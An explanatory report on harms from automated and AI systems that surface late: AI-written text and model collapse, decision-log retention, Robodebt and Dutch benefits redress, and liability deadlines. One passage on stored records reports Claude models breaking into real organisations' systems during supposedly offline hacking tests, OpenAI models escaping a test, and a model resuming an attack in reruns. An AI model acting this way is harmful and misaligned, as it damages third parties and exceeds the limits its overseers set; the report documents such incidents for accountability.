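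The evidence on political opinions is weaker because it comes largely from one experiment on one platform. A holdout group would have been especially useful here because its members have never had the algorithm, so comparing users with them can reveal effects that persist after the algorithm is switched off. Detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations takes only about 1,100 people in each group, and on X an effect of that size appeared within seven weeks. Twitter could have surveyed its holdout group in 2016 to learn whether its first algorithm had a similar effect, but the first published result came in 2026 and was for a later version.

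A holdout group would take longer to show an effect on depression, and it could show only the effect of ranking, because its members would still be using social media. If a platform had given 6,400 new teenage users an unranked feed in 2016 and compared them over five years with a similar group using the ranked feed, it could have detected an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations by 2021. It might still have underestimated the harm, because the teenagers with unranked feeds would have seen what their friends found in ranked feeds and shared.

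## AI-generated text in the web and in training data

An error in AI-written text can outlast the model that produced it, because people copy the text, archives store it and later models learn from it. In August 2026 roughly a quarter of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, so the archives that developers use for training already hold a lot of it. Developers now seem able to keep such text from ruining future models, as researchers have long feared it would, if they continue to add human writing to the training data. Removing a particular falsehood once models have learned it may be much harder.

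### How a nonsense phrase got into language models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron" in the next. The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently through an unrelated mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real technique. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

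The researchers then gave language models passages from the original papers to complete. The early models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, produced it consistently, and the error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. From what they knew of each model's training data, the researchers concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages going back to 2008. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) calls it one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI.

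According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist flagged the phrase in November 2022, but it appeared again in an Elsevier journal in February 2024. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

It is less certain that AI put the phrase into the later papers. The test shows that the models had learned it, but not that they would suggest it to someone writing a new paper. Authors may have copied one another. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, suspects that an AI model repeated the phrase and a network of fraudsters then plagiarised the text. The original error came from scanning software rather than a language model, but a chatbot's mistake could take the same route from web page to archive to later model.

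### Why switching off a model does not remove its errors

If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3 as soon as it first produced the phrase, the model would have stopped repeating it, but the phrase would have remained everywhere else.

| Where the phrase is | What removing it would take |
|---|---|
| Published papers | Each publisher corrects or retracts its own papers |
| Copies on other pages | Someone finds every copy and persuades its owner to change it |
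| Common Crawl's snapshots | The archive edits years of old snapshots, which hold millions of gigabytes |
| Datasets made from the snapshots | Every developer with a copy searches and cleans it |
| Later models | Each developer retrains its model or trains it further to avoid the phrase |

Even correcting the papers that used the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was slow. Springer Nature retracted one paper in 2024, and MDPI changed the wording in another to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about bacterial cellulose, and only later issued a correction. Retracted papers also usually stay online under a notice, where crawlers can still collect them.

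A developer could delete every page that contains the phrase before training the next model, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete articles about the error, from which a model could learn that the phrase is nonsense. This phrase is also unusually easy to search for. A keyword search would not find a wrong drug dose that a chatbot gave in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

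### A quarter of web pages in August 2026

The most thorough estimate of how much AI text the web contains comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the first from January 2019. It estimates that about 24 per cent of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited (95 per cent credible interval 22.9 to 24.4 per cent). The figure does not cover most social media, because the study left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text and Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind a login.

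Programs that detect AI text flag some human writing by mistake and miss some AI writing. If a detector flags a share s of AI-written pages, a share f of human-written pages and a share q of all pages, the true share of AI-written pages is

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

The study's main detector caught 72 per cent of the AI text in one large English test set and wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of human-written English pages. If it flagged 27 per cent of a set of pages, the true share of AI text would be (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.72 − 0.045), or 33 per cent.

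Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with separate error rates for different kinds of page and a second detector for pages in English. They measured false alarms by running the detectors on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. A more accurate commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages, which supports this assumption. They measured misses using collections of text they knew AI had written.

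The published interval is probably too narrow, because it relies on a weak estimate of how much AI text the detectors missed. The main detector caught between 66 and 100 per cent of the English AI text, depending on the collection. In the example, that range would put the true share between 24 and 37 per cent. The second detector cannot have narrowed this range much, because the results imply that it was hardly better than chance on real web pages. In other languages, the main detector caught only 36 per cent of the AI text in the available tests, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that no test covered.

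AI text is also unevenly spread. Its estimated share was 33 per cent on English pages and 17 per cent on pages with no English. It was nearly 30 per cent on .com sites but only about 6 per cent on .gov and .edu sites, which belong mostly to American public bodies and universities. The share was 12 per cent on the most heavily linked sites and 28 per cent on the least linked, so people who mostly visit well-known sites probably see less AI text than the average suggests.

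### Why other estimates range from 10 to 90 per cent

Many of the higher figures describe only new text, whereas the estimate of one in four covers all existing text, including pages older than ChatGPT. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) examined English-language websites as the Internet Archive had first recorded them, and found that AI had written or helped to write about 35 per cent of those published by mid-2025. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the search marketing firm Graphite puts the share at about half of new articles and reports that it has barely changed since early 2025. Graphite checked 55,400 English articles with three detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

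The highest figure was a forecast that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, which Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes to a 2022 Europol report. The forecast was far too high, at least for web pages.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower estimate, finding signs of AI in 10 per cent of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. The share was 35 per cent for pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but the Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date.

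Pew's 10 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 33 per cent that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages a month later, since both studies used Common Crawl and the same free detector. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors, but doing so at the 72 per cent detection rate would raise its figure only to about 13 per cent. Visokay and colleagues also left out very short pages, where AI text is probably rarer, and chose a different threshold for flagging a page. These choices may explain part of the remaining gap. But Pew got similar totals from a commercial detector, so the true share for English pages could be well below a third.

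### Model collapse

A model learns from a sample of text, which can miss rare things. Suppose 1 per cent of texts contain a certain dialect word. A model learns from 100 texts and writes 100 new ones, which become the only training data for the next model, and so on. The chance that the first 100 texts lack the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. By the fifth model, the chance that the word has disappeared is about 73 per cent, and once it has gone no later model can bring it back. Researchers call this kind of progressive loss of variety and accuracy model collapse.

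In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues proved that some simple statistical models inevitably collapse when each generation trains only on the previous one's output, and they found severe degradation in experiments. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) describes this result and related research. Most of that research also studied training on AI text alone, but some examined what happens when human data remain in the training data.

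*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Xiangyu Wang, 2026) shows how much the mixture of human and AI-generated text in training data matters. The experiment used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. The first generation trained on 2,000 human texts from Wikipedia, and each of the next seven trained on a mixture of new human texts and texts generated by the model before it. The table gives the last generation's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human text. The first generation's perplexity was 33.5.

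| AI share of each generation's training text | Perplexity of the eighth generation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33.5 |
| 25% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 35.9 |
| 75% | 38.6 |
| 100% | 126.9 |

Using fresh human text for even a quarter of the training data prevented most of the damage. The model still got slightly worse, and the decline had not clearly levelled off after eight generations.

### Why human data can prevent collapse

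In the dialect example, if half of each round's 100 texts were fresh human writing, the lost word would have a 40 per cent chance of returning in each round. Keeping old data also helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that linear models, a simple type of statistical model, need not collapse if developers keep all of the original human data.

In February 2026 Wang and colleagues extended the argument to a much wider range of models. In each round of their setup, new human text and new text from the current model join everything collected so far. The developer trains the next model on the whole collection and need not be able to tell the two apart. Let α be the human share of each round's new text. Suppose that a model trained on n human texts has an error that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−p). Then, apart from a small correction when p and α are equal, the error after t rounds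 shrinks at least as fast as

t^(−min(p, α)).

If p is 0.5 and 60 per cent of the new text is human, this limit on the error falls to a quarter of its starting value in 16 rounds. If only 25 per cent is human, the limit falls to a half in 16 rounds and takes 256 to reach a quarter. AI text can therefore slow learning a great deal without reversing it.

The proof assumes that human text keeps arriving in the same proportion and that human writing does not change. The guarantee would weaken if people wrote less and less for the web. Other studies have reached different results. Briesch and colleagues ran a similar loop with language models in 2023 and found that the text stayed coherent but became less varied. Dohmatob and colleagues proved, under different assumptions, that even a small share of AI text can cause collapse.

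Human data cannot correct errors that humans repeat. Wang and colleagues also show that if human data have a constant bias, models converge on the biased version. If scientists kept publishing "vegetative electron microscopy", a model could avoid collapse and still learn the phrase.

### Contamination as an epidemic

In practice, many models learn from the same web and add text to it, rather than following one another in a single chain. In June 2026 Xiangyu Wang proposed treating this as an epidemic that spreads between two populations, datasets and models. Contaminated datasets infect models during training, and contaminated models infect datasets with their output. Datasets recover through filtering and models through retraining, but either can be infected again.

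Let a be the monthly rate at which contaminated models infect datasets, and b the rate at which contaminated datasets infect models. Let c and d be the rates at which datasets and models stop being contaminated, through clean-up or retirement. Contamination persists if

R₀ = √(ab / cd)

is greater than 1. The main scenario has a = 0.216, b = 0.34, c = 0.119 and d = 0.09, which gives an R₀ of 2.6. Optimistic and pessimistic scenarios give 1.1 and 6.6. In the main scenario, the only single measures that bring R₀ below 1 are filtering based on watermarks and training enough models on clean data, and each needs to reach about 63 per cent coverage.

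These numbers deserve little weight. The equations treat each dataset or model as either contaminated or clean, and assume that they all mix evenly. When a simulation included a few very widely used models, the equations described it poorly. The value of *a* comes from a series of estimates in which AI text reaches 74 per cent of the web by April 2025. The 74 per cent figure is an extrapolation, and is about three times what Visokay and colleagues found sixteen months later.

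The main problem, which a more accurate series would not fix, is that Wang calculates a by adding the growth of AI text to c. This makes a larger than c whenever AI text is growing, and even with no growth the main scenario would give an R₀ of 1.9. The conclusion that contamination spreads is therefore largely built into the calculation.

The comparison with disease also doesn't suit AI text in general, because a model trained entirely on human writing still puts AI text on the web. It works better for a specific error, such as a nonsense phrase. A model that has never learned the phrase is unlikely to spread it, so removing the phrase from training data could interrupt its spread. Like the false records that agencies copied from one another, the phrase could then die out if people removed it faster than others repeated it.

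### Quality, falsehoods and inherited habits

Model collapse is a loss of general quality, and the evidence that it is severe comes mainly from experiments with little or no human data. On the web, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the monthly share of AI text and the rate of false statements. But AI-written sites were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. A loss of variety therefore seems more likely than a general decline in accuracy.

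A particular falsehood can persist in an otherwise excellent model. Researchers have seen successive models produce the same meaningless phrase, which is direct evidence, but the evidence rests largely on this one example. Snoswell and colleagues think it highly likely that other such errors exist. A less odd-looking error could easily have escaped notice.

New models might also pick up the habits of older ones, such as their style or attitudes. Visokay and colleagues expect this but did not test it. Bestvater and colleagues found that, on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. Such habits are therefore reaching the training data. Researchers could test whether models pick them up by training two models on equal amounts of web text, one with the AI-written pages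 and one without, and comparing how they write.

### Marks, filters, old archives and recalls

Several countries now require developers to mark AI-generated text. Dolezal and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because text watermarks are easy to circumvent. They suggest cryptographic proof of human authorship. Either method would help developers choose training data, but neither shows whether a text is true. The papers of 2017 and 2019, for example, could have carried valid proof that humans wrote them.

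Filtering can reduce the amount of AI text even with an imperfect detector. If 330 of 1,000 English pages contained AI text, a filter using the detector from the earlier example would remove about 238 of them along with 30 human pages, and the AI share would fall from 33 to about 13 per cent. That would leave plenty of human text to protect against collapse. But the same detector wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of older pages that combined English with another language, so the filter would discard a lot of human writing from bilingual sites.

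Falsehoods need a separate search, because a filter for AI text does not detect them. The Problematic Paper Screener, an automated tool, checks 130 million scientific articles a week for suspicious wording, which now includes "vegetative electron microscopy". It can find only errors that somebody has already reported.

Archives from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so developers can keep them as a permanent reserve of human writing. But they become less useful as the world changes, and the guarantee against model collapse requires new human text in every round of training. They also don't protect against older errors such as the nonsense phrase, which was online before GPT-3 existed.

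Recalling a contaminated dataset would be harder than recalling a faulty car, because there may be no list of who has a copy. Common Crawl (2025) describes its archive as open to anyone, and many developers refuse to say exactly what is in their training data. A public list of known errors, which developers could check before each training run, would be more practical. This would improve future models but not those already in use. For some errors, adding correct text may work better than deleting the wrong text. News articles now explain that "vegetative electron microscopy" is nonsense, and a model that learns from them may stop repeating it.

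## Records needed to find everyone affected

An organisation that makes decisions about named people could trace those affected by a faulty program, whereas nobody can list everyone who has read a false sentence on the web. If the organisation discovers in 2026 that a program it used from 2019 to 2022 was faulty, it needs to list everyone the faulty version assessed and work out what would have happened to each of them without the fault. It can do this only if it kept the right records before anyone knew about the fault.

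The EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, a minimum that is far too short for harms that take years to surface. Redress depends heavily on records, as two large cases show. Australia struggled to sort out the false debts from its Robodebt scheme, and the Netherlands may have compensated 20,000 people who were not victims of its childcare benefits scandal.

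### What a decision log needs to contain

A decision log records each output of a system, with its inputs, the system version and the person affected. Suppose the city program that wrongly removed housing allowances scored each household and proposed stopping the allowance of any with 50 points or more. A caseworker then approved or rejected each proposal. Version 2 counted holiday pay twice, so it gave one resident 56 points instead of 44. A caseworker approved the proposal, and the resident lost €100 a month.

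To put this right, the city needs eight pieces of information.

| If the log lacks | The city cannot tell |
|---|---|
| The person | Whom to contact |
| The time | Which rules and circumstances applied |
| The inputs | What her score should have been |
| The version | Whether the faulty version assessed her |
| The score | Whether the stored inputs reproduce the original result |
| The threshold | Whether the error changed the proposal |
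| The human action | Whether the caseworker followed the proposal |
| The consequence | What she lost |

Some missing records would cause more trouble than others. Without a record of which version made each decision, the city could still recheck every decision from the whole period, though this would be slow. Without the inputs, it would know that version 2 had assessed her but not whether the holiday pay made any difference. Without a record of whom each decision was about, it could count exactly how many people were harmed but couldn't compensate them, because it wouldn't know who they were.

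The log also needs entries for people who were not selected for review. If caseworkers review the 100 highest scores each month instead of every score above a threshold, whether one household is selected depends on the other households' scores. The city would then have to recalculate all of that month's scores to find out whether the resident would have avoided a review.

### Replaying old decisions

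Replay means running the old inputs through a corrected version of the system and comparing the results. With a fixed formula, this is exact and takes little work. The city could rescore every household in an afternoon and pick out those that drop below 50 points.

Replay cannot correct wrong inputs, however. If the letting agency's log lists the namesake's debt under the reliable tenant, a better program will reject her again. Earlier mistakes can also become inputs to later decisions, for example when a wrongful refusal counts against someone who reapplies. The agency would then have to replay the decisions in order, correcting each record before replaying the next.

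Replay also does not show what a person, such as one of the Dutch probation officers, would have done with the corrected score. A log of each officer's reasons would have helped, although the reasons people give are not always the real ones.

Some AI systems give different answers to the same input, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the old version rejects an application in 80 of 100 reruns and the corrected version rejects it in 20. If the correction never turns an acceptance into a rejection, the chance that the flaw caused the original rejection is

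(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 75 per cent.

The organisation must then decide whether 75 per cent is enough to compensate the applicant.

Stored records can also reveal harm that nobody had noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 recorded test runs, which the company began in July 2026 after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test. Within a day, staff found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet access. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A company that deleted its records after six months would have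 lost that evidence. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic already had the evidence but, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts.

The company also used the transcripts to restart the models from points in the middle of an incident. In the original run, one model had stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. In most of the reruns it carried on, so the original record alone would have given too favourable a picture of it.

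### Six months for logs, ten years for documents

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text of the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to decide who gets public benefits. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The developer and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise.

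For most systems, the Act states the purpose of the logs but does not list what they must contain. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, any input that led to a match and the identities of the people who verified the result. The operator of a benefits program might therefore comply with logs that are not detailed enough to reconstruct a resident's case.

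Developers must also keep technical documentation for ten years. It describes the system rather than the people it assessed, but replaying past cases may be impossible without it. The ten years start when the system goes on the market or into service, not when its use ends. Under such a rule, the duty to keep documentation for the Dutch student grant score introduced in 2012 would have expired in 2022, about a year before journalists exposed the problem.

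The next table estimates how many decisions would still have been in the log when outsiders identified the problem, for different retention periods. It assumes a steady number of decisions per month and automatic deletion at the end of each period.

| Case | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented housing program, found after 5 years | 10% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Dutch tax authority's risk model | 0% | 20% | 65% | 100% |
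| Dutch student grant score | 5% | 18% | 45% | 91% |

The tax authority's figure is zero because the authority had stopped using the model eight months before the Data Protection Authority published its report. In the housing example, a six-month log would contain 120 of the 1,200 victims. If the number of new victims each month had grown by 5 per cent a month, the log would contain a larger share, about 27 per cent, but the city would have lost track of some 5,550 people instead of 1,080.

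Six months of logs is enough for many incidents, since the median gap in Allmendinger and colleagues' study was about four months. But for the quarter of incidents with a gap of 485 days or more, a six-month log would cover at most about 38 per cent of that gap. The evidence on lags would support a regulator who argued that an "appropriate" period for a benefits system is much longer than the minimum.

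An operator can also keep deleting records while it disputes the harm. The letting agency took nine months to accept what the tenants' association had found. If it had kept logs for only six months and had not paused deletion, it would by then have deleted every record it held when the association came forward. An operator should therefore suspend deletion as soon as it receives a credible complaint.

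The European Union's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponing the duties but leaving the six-month and ten-year periods unchanged. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring program indefinitely without these duties applying.

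Under the Act's article on corrective action, a developer that discovers a breach must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and inform the organisations that use it. The article does not require anyone to trace the people already affected. Organisations must separately tell people when a high-risk system is used in decisions about them, which may help a little because those people can come forward if a fault is discovered later.

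### Keeping records without exposing people

Privacy is a better argument for deleting records than storage, which is rarely an obstacle. If the city reviewed 5,000 households a month and each entry took two kilobytes, ten years of entries would fit on a memory stick. But a complete log would show who was poor, who had debts and whom an official suspected of fraud. Thieves could steal it, and staff could use it for purposes nobody had agreed to. Frimpong warned that old scores from withdrawn systems can also feed into new decisions, so a log kept to repair harm could cause more harm.

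Under the Digital Omnibus, developers who use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If "corrected" means only that the new version is fair, they would have to delete the data before they could use it to find the people the old version discriminated against.

An organisation can reduce the risk by separating names from decisions. The city could replace each name in the log with a code and give the list linking codes to names to an independent body, which would release names only after someone had found a fault. The coded log would still need protection, because a few details, such as size, income and street, can be enough to identify a household.

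The city could also delete different fields at different times. It might keep full inputs for two years, then only the code, date, version, outcome and consequence for another eight. If a fault emerged in the seventh year, the city could no longer replay the decisions, but it could write to everyone the faulty version had assessed and ask for their documents again. That would be slower and less complete than replay, but much better than a public appeal for victims to come forward.

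The city could also give each person a digitally signed copy of their entry, so that they can later prove what the program used even if the city has deleted its own copy. But people lose documents, and those in the most trouble may be the least able to keep them, so these copies could supplement a central log but not replace it.

### Robodebt: finding the false debts

Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, was an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits dating back to 2010–11. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that it relied heavily on income averaging and that this did not produce accurate results.

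Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, the system prompted people to confirm or update their income online. If they did not respond or left gaps, it filled in their average income for the period of employment.

Averaging income over a year is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a casual worker is on an employer's books for a year of 26 fortnights. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 and nothing for the other 13, when she claims benefits. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less half of any earnings above A$200, so she is entitled to the full A$600 in each fortnight without work. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which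 would reduce the benefit to A$200. The system therefore calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

On 19 November 2019, Services Australia announced that it would stop raising debts by averaging. According to a submission by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the agency also promised to contact people whose debts were based only on averaging, and to offer to freeze their repayments while it reassessed the debts.

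To find everyone affected, Services Australia had to know how it had calculated each debt. Its page *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists four names for the scheme and notes that the agency used averaging for some debts but not all. A search by date or version would therefore have included debts calculated without averaging. Searching only for debts based entirely on averaging could have missed people such as someone who sent payslips for 20 fortnights but might have had the other six filled in with averages.

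InnovationAus' *ServicesAus’ tech systems made robodebt worse* reports the Ombudsman's finding that Services Australia could not pause recovery of all debts of one type without slow manual work. People could face demands for debts of a kind the agency already knew to be unreliable. The agency also had no plan to contact people who did not qualify for a refund, so they might never learn whether their debt had been affected. A searchable field in each debt's record showing how it was calculated would have made it much easier for the agency to freeze the debts and inform people.

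The agency had averaged incomes because it lacked the fortnightly figures, so recalculating the debts would have required payslips up to nine years old. Cancelling a debt was easier because it required only proof that the agency had used averaging. Cancellation probably benefited some people who really had been overpaid, but the agency could not show what they owed.

According to *Accountability and justice*, Australia's Robodebt scheme raised about A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against some 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a higher count of victims, more than 500,000.

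A complete list of Robodebt's victims would not have ensured adequate compensation. Besides refunding or waiving debts, Services Australia paid compensation to around 400,000 members of a class action in late 2022. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* calls these payments "pitifully low", because more than half the recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.

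The same agency has had trouble tracing people affected by an older error. From about 2003 to 2020, it unlawfully divided people's earnings between different fortnights. According to Austaxpolicy, the Ombudsman concluded that the agencies should have made more progress in identifying those affected, given how long they had known about the error.

### How the Dutch government identified victims

In the Netherlands, the government asked parents to come forward and then checked their claims. Nearly 70,000 people have registered as possible victims, according to Algorithm Register's *Overview of the status of those affected*. To pay the promised €30,000 quickly, the recovery organisation used a "light test", a program that applied fixed criteria to the authority's records. Algorithm Register's *KOT scheme* lists several of the criteria, including the amount reclaimed and whether the authority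 had accused the parent of intent or gross negligence. The list does not include selection by the risk model, so the recovery did not specifically look for people the model had selected.

The program sorted applicants into likely victims, possible victims and probable non-victims, and staff assessed the last two groups by hand. According to the magazine LINDA., 25,946 people applied before the first deadline in February 2021. Almost 15,500 qualified, and the organisation provisionally rejected about 9,500. According to the register, errors in the test meant that some people received money they were not entitled to, while others who were entitled had to wait a long time.

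Records were even less complete for former partners, who can receive €10,000. Algorithm Register's *Former Spouse Allowance Scheme* explains that the authority has registered partners only since 2012. For earlier years, the recovery organisation has to find their names in old letters about the benefit. It cannot identify everyone this way, and those it misses must apply for the money themselves.

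In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). NRC relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. The recovery organisation had treated these parents as victims because the tax authority had apparently stopped their benefits without sending the required letters, leaving them no chance to respond. Officials had warned from the beginning that many parents had received letters. If NRC's figure is right, the government paid at least €600 million to people who did not qualify.

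The ministry first replied that it could not determine the number without reassessing every file. In July, answering questions from parliament, Palmen (2026) called the newspaper's account incorrect or incomplete. She explained that until the summer of 2024 the recovery organisation had believed no complete record of the older letters existed. When parents said they had received none, the organisation took their word for it. The government's audit service later examined the records and found signs of a standardised process with consistent entries.

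Palmen's main objection is sound, because the records show that the authority sent a letter but not how the parent responded. Some parents handed in documents at a counter, where staff did not always register them properly. A missing letter was also only one possible sign of unfair treatment, so a parent might still qualify for other reasons. But Palmen considers it implausible that the authority lost replies to its mass mailings on a large scale, and 87 per cent of parents replied to those letters. This makes it likely that a substantial number of payments were based on a mistaken belief about the letters, even if nobody can confirm the figure of 20,000.

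Better records of the recovery itself might have settled the question. About 34,000 parents qualified in at least one year because of biased treatment by the authority, but the recovery organisation did not systematically record which circumstances had led to that finding. Palmen says nobody foresaw the need to do so at the start, when speed mattered most. She has ruled out reassessing all the parents because it would be impractical and likely to cause great distress.

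### Missing victims or paying others

When records are incomplete, a stricter eligibility test excludes more victims, and a more generous one leads to payments to more people who were not harmed. For example, if 10,000 people apply for €30,000 each and 6,000 of them are victims, approving every application would give €120 million to the 4,000 who were not harmed.

| Test | Victims paid | Victims missed | Others paid |
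|---|---|---|---|
| Documents required, incomplete records | 3,600 | 2,400 | 200 |
| Applicant's word accepted | 5,900 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Documents required, good records | 5,800 | 200 | 200 |

Accepting the applicant's word reaches 2,300 more victims than requiring documents, but it also pays 2,300 more people who are not victims, which costs €69 million. Keeping good records reaches almost as many victims and avoids nearly all of that cost.

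How generous to be depends on how bad each error is. If wrongly paying someone does harm c and wrongly refusing a victim does harm v, the government should pay whenever the chance that the applicant is a victim exceeds

c / (c + v).

If wrongly refusing a victim is three times as bad as wrongly paying someone else, the government should pay any applicant with more than a 25 per cent chance of being a victim. It would then be right to pay a group of applicants who each had a 40 per cent chance, even though it would expect 60 per cent of the money to go to the wrong people. A large number of mistaken payments therefore does not prove that the Dutch policy was wrong. After years of disbelieving honest parents, the State had good reason to consider a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment.

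That argument does not justify leaving useful records unexamined, since checking them could have reduced both errors. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports NRC's finding that wrongly recognising so many parents under the generous approach had delayed help for real victims. The government does not plan to reclaim any money, and wrongly recognised parents can still apply for further compensation. Palmen is exploring whether the letter records could help prevent excessive payments under those later schemes.

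More evidence may exist in old files from the tax authority's criminal investigators. In July 2026 officials were going through boxes of these files to decide which to destroy, and had not yet established whether the files were relevant to the parents' claims.

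## Liability and time limits for harm discovered late

People who learn late that an AI system harmed them may no longer be able to sue. Most legal systems give victims a few years to start a claim, and many add a final deadline that applies even if nobody could have discovered the harm in time. In Michigan, a man whose wages the state had seized over alleged benefit fraud lost his claim because he joined a lawsuit eleven months too late.

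New European Union product liability rules, which cover AI systems launched from 9 December 2026, give victims three years to sue from the day they learn what happened. But most claims still expire ten years after the product's launch, and the rules don't cover discrimination or purely financial loss.

### Why claims expire

A limitation period is the time a victim has to start a claim. Such limits exist partly because evidence disappears. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), Chief Justice Bridget McCormack imagined someone waiting 50 years to complain that officials had refused a permit for a church picnic. By then the records and witnesses would probably be gone, and the government could not defend itself.

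The discovery rule starts the limitation period only when the victim knew, or should have known, of the harm. The rule is meant to be fair, since nobody can act on a wrong they have no means of noticing. McCormack pointed out that people recognise a physical attack at once but may take much longer to realise that an official procedure was unlawful.

A discovery rule alone would leave companies open to claims forever, so many legal systems add a long-stop, which American lawyers call a statute of repose. It bars a claim after a fixed number of years even if the victim could not have known about the harm. Companies then know when their liability for old products ends, and insurers can work out how long they might have to pay claims.

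Some of the reasons for time limits on liability are weaker for software. A developer can keep an exact copy of a program for decades, whereas a machine wears out and witnesses forget. But the evidence survives only if somebody keeps it, and a court in 2033 might still judge a program from 2020 by standards that did not exist then.

The starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. Suppose a faulty score wrongs the same number of people every year for 13 years before anyone notices. If each victim has three years from the day of the wrong, 23 per cent of them can still sue when the fault comes to light. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which covers tenant-screening reports, allows two years from discovery but no more than five from the violation, so 38 per cent could sue. A long-stop that runs from the product's launch expires on the same day for every victim, so at that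 point a 15-year limit would bar none of them and a ten-year limit would bar them all.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and people can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (9 December before a correction in May 2026). A 1985 directive continues to govern products placed on the market earlier.

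The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) state that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, whether customers install the software or use it online. A developer that can still update a product also remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

Victims have three years to sue. The period starts only when they know, or should reasonably know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If a patient knows she is ill but has no reason to suspect a faulty program, the three years have not started.

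The long-stop is ten years from the product's launch. It rises to 25 years if the victim could not sue in time because of "the latency of a personal injury", which, according to the recitals, means symptoms that are slow to emerge. The extension therefore seems to help people whose harm appears late, but not those whose harm appears early and is detected late. A patient who falls ill at once and learns the cause 12 years later would probably be too late, though no court has yet ruled on this.

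A substantial modification, which can come from a software update or an AI system's own continued learning, starts a new ten-year period. If no safety rule sets a threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. Routine retraining that the developer planned for might not qualify, so a system could change a lot over ten years without extending anyone's right to sue.

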